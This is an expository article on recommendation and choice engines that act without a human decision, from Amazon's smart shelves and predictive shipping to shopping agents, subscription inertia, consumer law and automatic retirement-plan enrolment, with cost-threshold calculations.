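# Recommendation and choice engines that act on their own predictions: what happens when the human decision is removed

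## How a prediction becomes an action without a human decision

A recommendation engine is software that ranks options by how a person is likely to respond to them. It orders the films on a streaming service's front page, the products in an online shop and the posts in a news feed. For most of their history, these engines only produced the list, and a person decided whether to click, buy or look elsewhere. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an unwritten contract in which the system optimizes and the user evaluates. Some systems now act without waiting for the person to choose. They start the next video, reorder the printer paper or pay for the flight, and the person finds out as it happens or afterwards.

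### From data to action

Amazon's Dash Smart Shelf is a simple example of how data leads to a prediction and then to an action. The shelf is a scale that sits under something the household uses up, such as printer paper. Its weight readings are the data for a prediction, or estimate of something unknown, that the household will soon run out and want more of the same. A decision rule then turns the prediction into an action. According to Amazon's *Accidental or Unwanted Order from Dash Smart Shelf*, the weight must stay below a threshold for 12 continuous hours before Amazon places an order, presumably so that briefly lifting the pack off the shelf doesn't trigger one.

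Normally a person decides whether to act on a rule's result, and the shelf can work that way too. Its owner can switch it from ordering to reminding, so that when the weight crosses the same threshold, the owner gets a notification to act on or ignore. The point where someone must approve a recommendation before it takes effect is the human decision step. Amazon's *Change Dash Smart Shelf Reorder Settings* gives automatic ordering as the default, so the shelf starts out without this step. Changing the setting affects only what happens after the forecast, not its accuracy.

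In automatic mode, the owner can still override an automatic action, meaning refuse or reverse it. Amazon allows 24 hours to change or cancel an order, and a return after that. The owner therefore no longer approves each order in advance, and can cancel or return it only if somebody notices it.

Other appliances make the prediction differently. A dishwasher that follows Home Connect's *Amazon Dash Replenishment Service (DRS)* subtracts one tablet from a counter at each wash, rather than weighing the supply, and triggers an order when 12 remain. The count becomes wrong if someone uses tablets from another box, and correcting it by hand can also trigger an order. Sub-Zero's *Amazon DART Overview* describes something closer to a real forecast, in which the system times orders to arrive before supplies run out and spaces them according to how fast the household uses the supplies. The confirmation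 email states the price, which may have risen since the last order, so an owner who agreed to automatic detergent orders has agreed to that price only in a weak sense.

### Recommendation engines and choice engines

The shelf makes one prediction about one product. A recommendation engine makes a great many and learns from the answers. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, model the process as a loop. The engine picks an action, such as which videos to show. The user picks a response, which reveals something about the user's tastes and settles how well the engine's choice paid off. Then the loop starts again. In their simplified model the engine takes the action a with the highest expected utility:

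EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

Here s is the present situation, s′ is a situation that might follow, P is the predicted chance that it does, and U is the value the engine assigns to that outcome. The sum runs over all the outcomes. The decision rule is to take the action with the largest EU. For a video recommender, U is typically a measure of clicks. The user's own aims, such as entertainment or news, count only to the extent that they affect what the user clicks.

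A click is both the person's decision and the engine's evidence of what that person wants. A system that acts by itself loses some of both. If nobody cancels an automatic order of printer paper, the owner may have wanted it or may never have opened the email about it.

A choice engine, as Cass Sunstein (2024) uses the term in *Brave New World?*, takes in some information about a person and recommends what that person ought to choose. For example, someone who wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and has at least eight hours of battery life might get back a short list. This aim differs from ranking options by likely clicks, though the underlying technology may be much the same. Sunstein allows that a choice engine might just be an algorithm that records which laptops people with certain characteristics tend to prefer, and he warns that self-interested operators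 could run one. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) defends choice engines partly on the ground that they preserve autonomy, a claim that is easiest to accept while the engine only recommends.

### Four ways to lose the decision step

The simplest way to turn a prediction into an action without a human decision is a default, the outcome that takes effect if a person does nothing. Many American employers use what Sunstein calls "something like a Choice Engine" for retirement saving. They enrol employees in a particular plan based on what they know about them, and anyone who objects can opt out. How often people opt out depends on inertia, the tendency to leave an outcome in place because changing it takes effort or attention. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* likens inertia to a cognitive "tax" on leaving the status quo.

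Auto-accept is a setting under which recommendations take effect without anyone approving them. Amazon's smart reorders for connected devices work this way once a customer activates them. Amazon's *What Are Low Supply Notifications & Smart Reorders?* explains that activating them also turns off low-supply notifications, so the customer cannot have both. Unlike a default, auto-accept rests on a decision someone made once about a whole class of future actions. That consent has some value, but it becomes outdated as needs change. For example, a household that turned on reordering when it had a baby may no longer need nappies.

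With continuous play, the next item starts automatically when one ends. The viewer chooses the first video, and the later ones play unless the viewer steps in. Each action is tiny compared with a pension plan or even a pack of paper, but it recurs every few minutes. The viewer can stop the video at any point but can't recover the time already spent watching.

The newest way to remove the human decision is to hand a task to an AI agent, a system that carries it out in several steps. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the example of a shopper who asks for the best wireless earbuds under $250 that work well with an iPhone. The shopper has approved a purpose and a price limit. The agent chooses the model, the seller and the actual price, and completes the purchase if it has authority to pay. Some agents pause along the way, but not always to let the user make a decision. Zhou, Roy and colleagues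 (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, reviewed nine agent systems and found that those which paused did so because they could not continue, for example without a login or payment details. A user who types in a password at that point lets the agent continue without being asked whether its work so far is right.

### Whose decision it was

In all these examples, the person who isn't asked for approval is the person the system serves. The shelf's owner pays for the paper, uses it, and is inconvenienced if the order was a mistake.

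Other systems make predictions about a person for an institution to use. A bank estimates whether an applicant will repay, and a benefits agency estimates whether a claimant has cheated. A loan officer or caseworker used to decide whether to act on the prediction. Removing that person differs from removing a shopper's click because the institution saves staff time, while the applicant or claimant bears most of the loss from a wrong decision. The applicant or claimant also may not know that a prediction was involved, and often cannot cancel the decision within 24 hours or at all. Overriding it usually requires an appeal or human review, which is a check by someone with the power to change the outcome.

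An official can also sign off on a system's predictions without deciding much. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A caseworker who approves every flag is still recorded as having made the decisions, and counting signatures will not distinguish that caseworker from one who assesses each case.

### When asking is worth the trouble

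Asking people to choose imposes decision costs, which are the time, effort and worry that a choice takes. Error costs are the losses from an action that was wrong or that the person did not want. Sunstein's 2014 work on predictive shopping weighs these costs against each other. A small calculation can illustrate the test, though the formula and numbers are not Sunstein's.

Suppose that asking costs c, and that a person who is asked always chooses correctly. Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, L the loss from an unwanted action left in place, r the chance that the person reverses an unwanted action, and k the cost of reversing it. Then

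cost of asking = c

cost of acting = (1 − p) × [(1 − r) × L + r × k]

The part in square brackets is the average cost of a wrong action, given that some people accept it and lose L while the others undo it and lose k. Suppose an unwanted item costs $20, returning it takes $5 worth of effort, half of all buyers return it, and answering a question takes $0.50 worth of effort. A wrong action then costs $12.50 on average. If the prediction is right 99% of the time, acting costs an average of $0.125, so it makes sense to act without asking. At 90%, acting costs $1.25, so it makes sense to ask. Acting and asking cost the same at 96%.

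The break-even point moves a good deal when one of the other numbers changes.

| Assumption changed | Average cost of a wrong action | Acting is cheaper when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.50 | 96.0% |
| Nine in ten people reverse an unwanted action | $6.50 | 92.3% |
| One in ten do | $18.50 | 97.3% |
| The loss is $2,000, not $20 | $1,002.50 | 99.95% |
| Asking costs $0.05, not $0.50 | $12.50 | 99.6% |

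The stakes matter most in setting how confident a system must be before it acts without asking. This threshold should also be higher when asking the user is easy, or when people tend to leave the system's choices in place. A designer who assumes that customers will return unwanted items will set the threshold too low if customers mostly keep them.

The result also depends on two assumptions, that p is accurate and that people choose correctly when asked. If the system reports 99% but is right only 95% of the time, acting costs about $0.63 and asking would have been better. If people err one time in twenty, at the full $20 each time, asking costs $1.50, which is more than acting costs at 90%. Much of the case for choice engines depends on people making mistakes like these.

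Researchers in human–computer interaction reached a similar rule long before AI agents could shop. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program of the late 1990s that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Under the paper's rule, a program should act when the expected value of acting is higher than that of doing nothing. The probability at which the two are equal is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. If an unwanted calendar window causes one unit of annoyance and a wanted one saves three, the program should act above 25%. When the program can also ask the user, there are typically two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them and acted above the higher one, and users could set both. The threshold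 for acting also rises when the user is deep in other work, because an interruption then does more harm.

LookOut handled one decision at a time. An agent may take ten steps to finish a purchase, and if each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time. By the figures above, that drop is enough to make asking better than acting. But asking at every step brings back the work that the agent was meant to save. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places a few confirmations between steps to minimize total time, and tested it with 48 people supervising agents. Compared with a single check at the end, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of the participants preferred them. Completion time includes finding and repairing the agent's mistakes, so the gain would presumably be smaller with an agent that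 made fewer.

The penalty for asking a question can also determine how long an agent works alone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats human attention as scarce and penalizes the agent for each question. In one worked case, the best policy is to ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six failed searches if it is 60.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions always warrant approval, and it counts purchases among them, along with deleting files and sending emails. This flat rule is simpler to apply and harder to get badly wrong. But it fits the smart shelf poorly, because the owner has a day to cancel an order, which makes the order partly reversible. r and k describe such an order better than "reversible" or "irreversible" does.

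### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats choosing as a burden, but some people enjoy it. It also assumes that people have a preference before anyone asks. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that people often form their preferences by looking at the options, as when choosing a dress for a friend's wedding. They therefore rate that choice as a poor candidate for delegation, even though they class its stakes as low. People also learn by choosing, and someone who has never compared two pension plans is poorly equipped to notice a bad one.

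L also leaves out responsibility. When a person has approved an action, somebody can answer for it. When an agent acts on a recommendation, the fault may lie in the data, the model or the agent's reading of the request, and the person harmed may have no way of telling which. L also omits harm to others, because it counts only what the person served by the system loses. One could add more terms, but somebody would have to put a number on each. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), for example, scores an agent's options with separate penalties for interruption, questioning, faulty execution and privacy, plus a term for long-term benefits that the user endorses.

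The formula's most awkward omission is the provider's interests. It assumes that whoever sets the threshold wants to minimize the customer's costs. But the shop keeps the sale when a customer doesn't return an unwanted item, and it often decides how hard returning it will be. Burr and colleagues describe the interaction as cooperative when the engine's goals match the user's, and as partly competitive to the extent that they differ. A seller that applies the same calculation to its own profits may set the threshold at 90%, or at 60%, and gain whenever a customer fails to return an unwanted item.

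## Predictive shopping: goods sent before anyone orders them

In predictive shopping, a seller forecasts what a person would buy, sends it and charges for it without waiting for an order. A smart shelf, by contrast, reorders a product that its owner picked. Predictive shopping raises the question of why people should have to place orders if a seller can predict their purchases almost perfectly. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, used the idea to examine how much active choosing is worth.

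### The argument for skipping the order

The argument for predictive shopping is that it saves people the effort of making routine decisions. Someone buying soap for the fortieth time learns little from the purchase, and a seller who could have predicted the order with near certainty learns almost nothing from it. Placing the order still takes a few minutes, and a household that forgets runs out of soap. If the forecasts are good enough, automatic purchase gives people what they would have chosen.

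Sunstein's title refers to people who would rather not choose. A busy parent who hands the household shopping to a reliable system has made a choice, and a rule meant to protect choice by making that parent place every order would override it. The principle that people ought to choose for themselves is therefore not enough to justify such a rule.

Sunstein still raises several objections. Tastes change, and a forecast based on past purchases may miss the change. Someone who bought the first nine books in a crime series may not want the tenth. Automatic purchases could also hide the change, because the seller would be learning from sales the customer never asked for. Sellers may also serve their own interests, perhaps by sending a more expensive brand or sending the usual one too often, and they then benefit from customers' inertia. Choosing can also be a pleasure and a way of learning. Sunstein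 gives weight to the learning, which can be a reason to choose actively even when the prediction would have been right.

All of this matters more for books than for household basics like soap and paper towels. Many readers go to a bookshop partly to browse and develop their taste, which few people want to do when buying basics.

Sunstein proposes that sellers ask people whether they want to enrol, and not enrol anyone by default. Those who say yes then receive goods without being asked again. This suits people who enjoy shopping, since they can decline, but it does less to address the other objections: tastes can change after enrolment, the seller has the same opportunity to send too much, and inertia makes people less likely to cancel their enrolment as well as less likely to return unwanted goods.

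Sunstein also presents some empirical results, in which most people rejected predictive shopping in favour of choosing for themselves. Asking people whether they want to enrol suits this split, because the majority can stay out while the rest join, and a seller doesn't need a majority to start such a service.

### Amazon's patent and the shop at the door

In December 2013 Amazon received a US patent for "anticipatory package shipping". The abstract in RPX's *Method and System for Anticipatory Package Shipping* describes a method in which the company packs an item, sends it to a chosen geographical area without a complete delivery address, and fills in the address while the package is on its way. Reuters Events' *Amazon Looks To Ship Stuff Before You Order It* lists the data behind the prediction, including previous orders, searches, wish lists, shopping cart contents and how long a cursor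 hovers over an item.

In the cautious version, the package waits at a shipping hub or on a truck until somebody orders it. Customers still decide whether to buy, and they get the goods sooner. If no order comes, Amazon has paid for a wasted journey, so it has good reason to predict carefully. The title of PBS NewsHour's *Amazon plans to ship packages before you buy them* (2014) fits this version, in which Amazon ships the package before the purchase and delivers it afterward.

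The patent, as quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Forget Drones*, also covers packages "speculatively shipped to a physical address" without a full addressee. If people don't want the goods and a return would be expensive, Amazon could offer them a discount or make the item a gift, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Amazon ship items before you've even purchased them?*

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb took the idea further in a thought experiment about a dial that raises the accuracy of Amazon's predictions. At low settings, the company does best by waiting for orders, because customers would return most of what it sent unasked. Past some setting, it earns more by sending goods first and letting people keep what they want and return the rest. Better predictions alone would cause this switch. It would then also be profitable for Amazon to invest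 in collecting returns, for instance with trucks that make regular pickups.

People still decide whether to buy in this scenario, but only after delivery. Much depends on what happens if they do nothing, because buying becomes the default if an unopened box counts as a sale.

It is unclear whether Amazon ever used either version of its patent. A patent lets its owner stop others from using a method, and owners often don't use the method themselves. Amazon did put more modest products into people's homes. Its Dash button ordered a product when someone pressed it, and the customer chose which product, as with the smart shelf.

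### Why a seller may act too early

The dial suggests that a seller will wait until its predictions are good. A small calculation, which is neither Sunstein's nor the three economists', shows why it might not. Let m be the seller's margin on an unwanted item that the customer keeps, s the seller's cost when the item comes back, and r the share of unwanted items that people return. Then

seller's profit per mistake = (1 − r) × m − r × s

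and mistakes pay whenever

r < m / (m + s)

Suppose m is $8 and s is $4. The seller then profits from its mistakes as long as people return fewer than two thirds of them. The formula doesn't include the accuracy of the predictions. If people return half of what they didn't want, the seller makes $2 on average from each mistake, so it would profit even if it sent parcels at random.

The results are very different for the customer. The table assumes, as in the earlier cost calculation, that an unwanted item costs the customer $20 if they keep it and $5 worth of effort if they return it.

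| Share of unwanted items returned | Seller's average profit per mistake | Customer's average loss per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.80 | $18.50 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $12.50 |
| Two thirds | $0 | $10.00 |
| 90% | −$2.80 | $6.50 |

Accuracy begins to matter to the seller once customers return more than two thirds of the mistakes, but the seller may still send goods on predictions that are far too unreliable for the customer. Suppose customers return 90% of the mistakes, and each correct prediction earns the seller $8 on a sale it would otherwise have missed. Sending goods unasked is then profitable if the prediction is right 26% of the time. It has to be right 92% of the time for the customer to be better off than if the seller had asked, since answering would have taken only 50 cents' worth of effort. If the customer would have bought the item from the same seller anyway, and a correct parcel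 adds only $1 of profit, the seller needs to be right 74% of the time, which narrows the gap.

Sellers also have some control over r. They can raise it by enclosing a prepaid label, or lower it by making the returns page hard to find or offering a discount. In this example, a discount of up to $12 would leave the seller better off than taking the item back at a loss of $4. The discount in Amazon's patent is therefore a sensible way to save a sale after a bad prediction, but it also makes bad predictions less expensive for the seller.

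The calculation's main omission is the seller's reputation. If every mistake, kept or returned, also costs the seller $3 of future business, the break-even return rate falls from 67% to 42%. A big retailer that hopes to sell to the same household for decades might lose much more than $3 by annoying it. The temptation to send unordered goods is greatest for sellers who don't expect to see the customer again, or whose customers have nowhere else to go.

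### Evidence from forgotten subscriptions

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often people undo purchases they don't want. Subscriptions provide a large-scale test because they also charge people who do nothing. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used records from a payment card network to study ten popular American services, including entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers.

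NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* uses the fact that payment cards expire or get lost. A subscriber with a new card usually has to give the service the new details, so for that one month doing nothing ends the subscription. Cancellations jumped at all ten services, but they should barely have changed if people were paying only for services they still wanted and were willing to spend a minute on. Among people whose cards were replaced a year after they signed up, retention dropped at the replacement, then returned to its earlier trend and ended at around 35% after two years.

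The data cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for the jump. People may have forgotten that they were paying until the new card reminded them. Or they may have known all along but found cancelling too much trouble, in which case some left when their card changed because renewing now took effort. Einav and colleagues therefore built a model for each explanation.

In the inattention model, the probability that a subscriber thinks about the subscription in an ordinary month averages 0.18 and ranges from 0.04 to 0.50 across services. Someone who has stopped valuing a service takes five or six months on average to consider cancelling it at 0.18, and about two years at 0.04. In this model, inattention raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average compared with full attention, and by 14% to more than 200% depending on the service. The model based on the trouble of cancelling gives an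 average increase of 120%.

Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, though they call the evidence circumstantial. It includes a 2021 survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

This supports the main assumption of the seller's calculation, that a firm can earn a great deal from purchases people no longer want, but it doesn't give a return rate for parcels. A parcel is harder to overlook than a charge on a card statement, but returning it is more work than cancelling a subscription, at least when cancelling takes one click. The estimates also treat the initial pool of subscribers as fixed, although some people foresee their own inertia and don't sign up. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. A seller that relies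 on inertia therefore loses some customers at the start, and the same foresight may help explain why most people in Sunstein's results rejected predictive shopping.

One remedy would be to make people choose again from time to time. Requiring an active choice every six months removes 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model, and cancelling by default every six months removes 48% in the other model. For predictive shopping, that would mean repeating Sunstein's enrolment question twice a year. This should help if people mostly forget. But if they mostly find cancelling a chore, making it easier to leave would be better, because a regular question creates a new chore for everyone who is happy with the service.

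### Parcels nobody ordered

American law already makes it bad business to mail people goods they didn't order and charge for what they keep, the crudest form of predictive shopping. Under the U.S. Code's *Mailing of unordered merchandise*, recipients may treat such goods as a gift and keep, use or discard them without owing anything. The text in FindLaw's *Mailing of unordered merchandise* also forbids the sender to bill for them. In the calculation above, the seller therefore gets no revenue from an item the customer keeps and loses the cost of the goods. Good predictions don't help, because even a delighted recipient doesn't have to pay.

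Under Article 27 of the European Union's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, consumers likewise owe nothing for unsolicited goods, and their silence does not count as consent.

Enrolment changes the legal position because the American statute defines unordered merchandise as goods mailed without the recipient's "prior expressed request or consent", and a person who has joined a programme has given some form of consent. It is less clear how specific that consent must be. Agreeing to receive more of the same detergent is close to placing an order, but agreeing to receive whatever a seller expects one to like is much less so, especially when the item is expensive, such as a $200 coat.

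A German case shows how demanding the law can be even when a person places the order. Amazon's Dash button was a small wireless device that a household could stick to an appliance such as a coffee machine. After choosing a product in an app, the customer could reorder it by pressing the button. According to svlaw, the customer could cancel free of charge in the app within 15 minutes. A consumer group sued, and in January 2019 the Higher Regional Court of Munich ruled against Amazon.

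The headnotes to OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019) identify two faults in the button itself. It did not state clearly that pressing it created an obligation to pay, and it did not show customers the total price and the product's main features immediately before they ordered. The Conversation traces the second requirement to EU consumer law, so the issue is not limited to Germany.

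The court also struck out terms that allowed the price, delivery cost and seller to change between orders, and allowed Amazon to send a substitute if the chosen product was unavailable. Associated Press' *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019) reports that the brand could also change, but the clause quoted in the headnotes limits substitutes to the same brand. The ruling was not yet final. The Munich court had not allowed a further appeal, and Amazon planned to challenge that decision before Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Becker, *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button*, 2019).

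Pressing the button was a human decision, but it failed because the person could not see what they were agreeing to. A predictive seller has no button to label, so it would have to rely on terms accepted at enrolment. The court struck out terms that left the price open, among others.

### When silence counts as a yes

In the United States, once a customer has enrolled, the relevant law is mostly the law on "negative options", terms under which a seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, traces the practice to book and record clubs such as Columbia House. The club announced its next selection and mailed it to every member who didn't decline in time. This was predictive shopping with a very weak prediction, since the club sent the same record to a great many people.

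The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, made a rule for these clubs in 1973. *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (FTC, 2026) says members must have at least ten days to reject a selection, and if they get less, the seller must credit the return and pay the postage. These requirements would suit predictive shopping rather well. Advance notice lets people refuse goods before they are sent, and the postage rule raises costs for a seller that doesn't give them enough time. But the rule covers only plans that announce each shipment, so a seller that sent goods to enrolled customers without announcing them would probably fall outside it. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that just 25 sellers were subject to the rule.

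The main federal law for online sales is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It requires a seller to disclose all material terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. An ordinary subscription can meet the disclosure requirement with a price and a renewal date. The requirement is harder to apply to predictive shopping, because nobody knows at enrolment what the seller will send or what it will cost.

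In 2024 the FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have covered every kind of negative option and, as Rijo notes, required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, days before businesses had to comply in full, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The decision brought back the narrow rule of 1973, though the court did not reject the substance of the broader one. In March 2026 the FTC invited comments on whether it needs a new rule. Complaints about negative options had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, though some of that rise may be because people have many more subscriptions. The FTC also acknowledges that negative options can substantially benefit both customers and sellers.

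States and cities have moved faster. Jones Day (2026) counts roughly 30 states with automatic-renewal laws, some stricter than the rule the court struck down. Lockhart (2026) reports in *'Click to cancel' rule now protects CT consumers from auto-renewal* that Connecticut's new protections were in force by July 2026. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) report in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* that New York City's rule requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start.

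The FTC is still suing under the 2010 law, and one of its newest cases concerns something close to automatic replenishment of a highly predictable purchase. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* reports that on 2 October the FTC and the attorneys general of Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer, partly over a subscription called AutoRefill. They allege that the retailer failed to tell customers properly how to cancel it.

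## Choice engines and automatic enrolment in retirement plans

Automatic enrolment in a retirement plan relies on the same inertia that makes forgotten subscriptions profitable, but it is meant to help the person who does nothing. The usual plan in the United States is the 401(k), a tax-advantaged account into which employees pay part of their salary, often with a matching contribution from their employer. Federal law now requires automatic enrolment in most 401(k) plans set up since the end of 2022. Sunstein proposes going further, with a choice engine that would pick the plan to suit each employee.

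### The mistakes a choice engine should correct

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) proposed using AI to help people who lack information or make predictable errors of judgement. One such error is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the near future. A worker who saves nothing at 30 and is poor at 70 has imposed a cost on their future self. Economists call this cost an internality, by analogy with an externality, which is a cost that people impose on others.

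The idea assumes that the worker and the pensioner are the same person. Sunstein accepts that assumption, but acknowledges that someone who regarded next year's self as a stranger would not clearly be making a mistake by neglecting that self. In practice, it is also hard to show that present bias is at work. Sunstein cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. But Sunstein also cites research in which buyers responded to petrol prices, and in which telling them more about fuel economy did not change what they bought. Someone who saves nothing for retirement may likewise be neglecting the future, or may be sensibly paying off a credit card first.

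The argument for personal recommendations is that people respond differently to the same measure. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than people who lack it, even though helping the second group is a central purpose of the labels. In a large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A policy can therefore shift average behaviour in the right direction and still make people worse off overall. Automatic enrolment carries the same risk, since it may do nothing for employees who would have joined anyway and harm those who would be better off outside the plan but never get round to leaving.

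An engine with enough data about each person could, in principle, steer only the people who need steering. It could also count costs to others, for instance by adding $100 per ton of carbon emissions when it ranks cars, either by default or only when the buyer asks.

### From a list of plans to a deduction from pay

A non-paternalistic choice engine for retirement saving might simply list a few suitable plans and let the employee pick. Sunstein names a mildly paternalistic version without defining it, though a default that people can easily leave would presumably count. A moderately paternalistic engine puts real obstacles in front of certain choices. An employee who wants a high-fee plan might have to read a warning, answer an "are you sure?" question and click several times. A highly paternalistic engine forbids every plan except the one it selects, or makes the others extremely hard to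 get.

The obstacles in the moderate version raise k, the burden of reversing an automatic action in the earlier calculation. Sunstein calls such obstacles "light patterns" when they help people, as opposed to the "dark patterns" that companies use against their customers. The two could look identical on screen, because whether three extra clicks help or harm an employee depends on whether the engine's preferred plan is better for that employee.

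Sunstein thinks it is reasonable to enrol each employee automatically in the plan most likely to improve that person's well-being, given everything relevant that the employer knows. The engine would estimate how well each plan would serve the employee, a decision rule would select the plan with the highest estimate, and payroll software would start the deductions. The employer could instead email the estimate to the employee as advice, but with automatic enrolment the only decision left to the employee is whether to opt out.

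Sunstein admits that finding the best plan for, say, a risk-averse man of 50 with two children and an income of $150,000 could be daunting, although many plans would be easy to rule out. It is also hard to check whether the prediction was right, because a retirement plan's results take decades to appear, whereas a shop knows within weeks whether a customer has returned a parcel. During those decades, the employer can see only that the employee has stayed in the plan, which is poor evidence that it suits them.

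### What happened when one employer stopped asking

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically in April 1998. The default contribution was 3% of pay, all of which went into a money market fund, a low-risk investment similar to cash. People hired during the previous year still had to sign up themselves. Madrian and Shea compared the two groups when each had been at the company for between 3 and 15 months. The company had also started letting employees into the plan sooner, but Madrian and Shea found that this made little or no difference.

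| | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Share of employees in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Share in the plan, in the pay group with the lowest participation | 13% | 80% |
| Average contribution of those in the plan | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |
| Average contribution across all employees | 2.7% of pay | 3.8% of pay |
| Share contributing 3%, all in the money market fund | 1% | 61% |

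The average contribution across all employees rose by about 1% of pay, much less than one might expect from the jump in participation. This average is the share of employees in the plan multiplied by the average contribution of those in it.

An employer that treated silence as approval would conclude that 61% of its new staff wanted the default combination, which only 1% of earlier employees had. Madrian and Shea attribute the difference partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default as investment advice from the company. The default therefore worked as a recommendation, although nobody had tailored it to individual employees.

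Automatic enrolment also cost some employees money. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of new employees stayed at the automatic 3% contribution rate but would otherwise have joined at a different rate. Most people who chose for themselves contributed 6% or more. After a year's service, the company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of pay. An employee on $40,000 who contributed 3% instead of 6% would therefore miss $600 a year in matching contributions. The automatic group also put 80% of its contributions into the money market fund, while earlier employees put roughly 70% of theirs into shares.

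*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that automatic enrolment had little effect on the average assets people accumulated, because low default contribution rates and cautious default funds roughly offset the gain from higher participation. People at the bottom of the savings distribution still gained, because far fewer of them saved nothing. Sunstein warns about this pattern, in which one rule helps some people and holds others back. A personalised default might keep the gain without the loss.

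### Smaller gains over a working life

Madrian and Shea's comparison covers the first 15 months of one job, and Americans change jobs often. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) covers nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Escalation raises an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year, up to a limit, unless the employee opts out. The paper compares 62,430 people who joined in the year after a change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

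Some of these people stayed for months and others for years. To put them on the same scale, Choi and colleagues calculated a balance for each employee month by month:

b(t) = 1.05^(1/12) × b(t − 1) + c(t) × (1 + m(t) × v) / 12

Here b is the balance as a share of annual pay, c is the contribution rate, m is the employer's match, and v is the share of the match that has vested, meaning the employee can keep it after leaving. Every account earns 5% a year, so market swings don't affect the comparison. Choi and colleagues then subtracted withdrawals and worked out the steady contribution rate that would have produced the same final balance with no match or withdrawals.

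An employee who contributes 3% of pay for a year with a 50% match builds up 4.5% of annual pay, before investment returns. If the employee leaves before any of the match has vested, 3% remains. Employees in the study cashed out 42% of their balances when they left, and at that average rate about 1.7% of annual pay would stay in retirement savings.

Across the nine firms, the older method of extrapolating from first-year contributions estimated an average gain of 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% once Choi and colleagues counted job changes, unvested matches, withdrawals and opt-outs. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6%, escalation on top of existing enrolment added 0.2%, and introducing both together added 0.8%.

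If a worker's pay never changes and their savings earn 5% a year, an extra 0.6% of income saved over 40 years would grow to about nine months' pay, while an extra 2.6% would grow to about three years' pay.

Part of the gap closed because employees who had to enrol themselves did so later, and then raised their contributions faster than the automatic group. Many people also refused escalation. In a larger sample of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third. An earlier estimate had put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. Inertia appears to be weaker for escalation than for enrolment. Acceptance was above 60% in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, and Choi and colleagues suspect it was lower in their sample because employees there noticed the increases more.

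Nine firms is a small sample, and between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years. The calculation also assumes that people who leave find a similar plan at their next firm and behave the same way there. But when Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's higher acceptance rates, the gain from introducing both policies rose only to 1.1%. Choi still considers the effects positive overall, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*.

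An early withdrawal can be the right choice, since someone who has just lost a job may need the money more at 35 than at 70. The effects of automatic enrolment on debt are mixed. Beshears and colleagues (2024), cited by Choi and colleagues, found that extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the savings that automatic enrolment created, but that the people enrolled were less likely to fall into financial distress.

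These results should lower expectations for a choice engine that works only on an employee's first day. Even a perfect choice of plan would do little about the money people forfeit or cash out when they leave. Choi and colleagues suggest carrying a worker's contribution rate over to the next job automatically, or basing the escalated rate on age rather than time with the current employer. They also suggest making it harder to withdraw money early from old accounts. Restricting withdrawals would preserve more savings, but it would remove an override that some people have good reason to use.

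### Defaults that differ from person to person

Most defaults still apply one rate to everybody. New Zealand's national savings scheme, KiwiSaver, has a default contribution of 3.5% of pay from April 2026 and 4% from April 2028, according to the country's Retirement Commission. Members can apply to pay 3% for up to a year, but the starting rate is the same for a 22-year-old renter and a 60-year-old homeowner.

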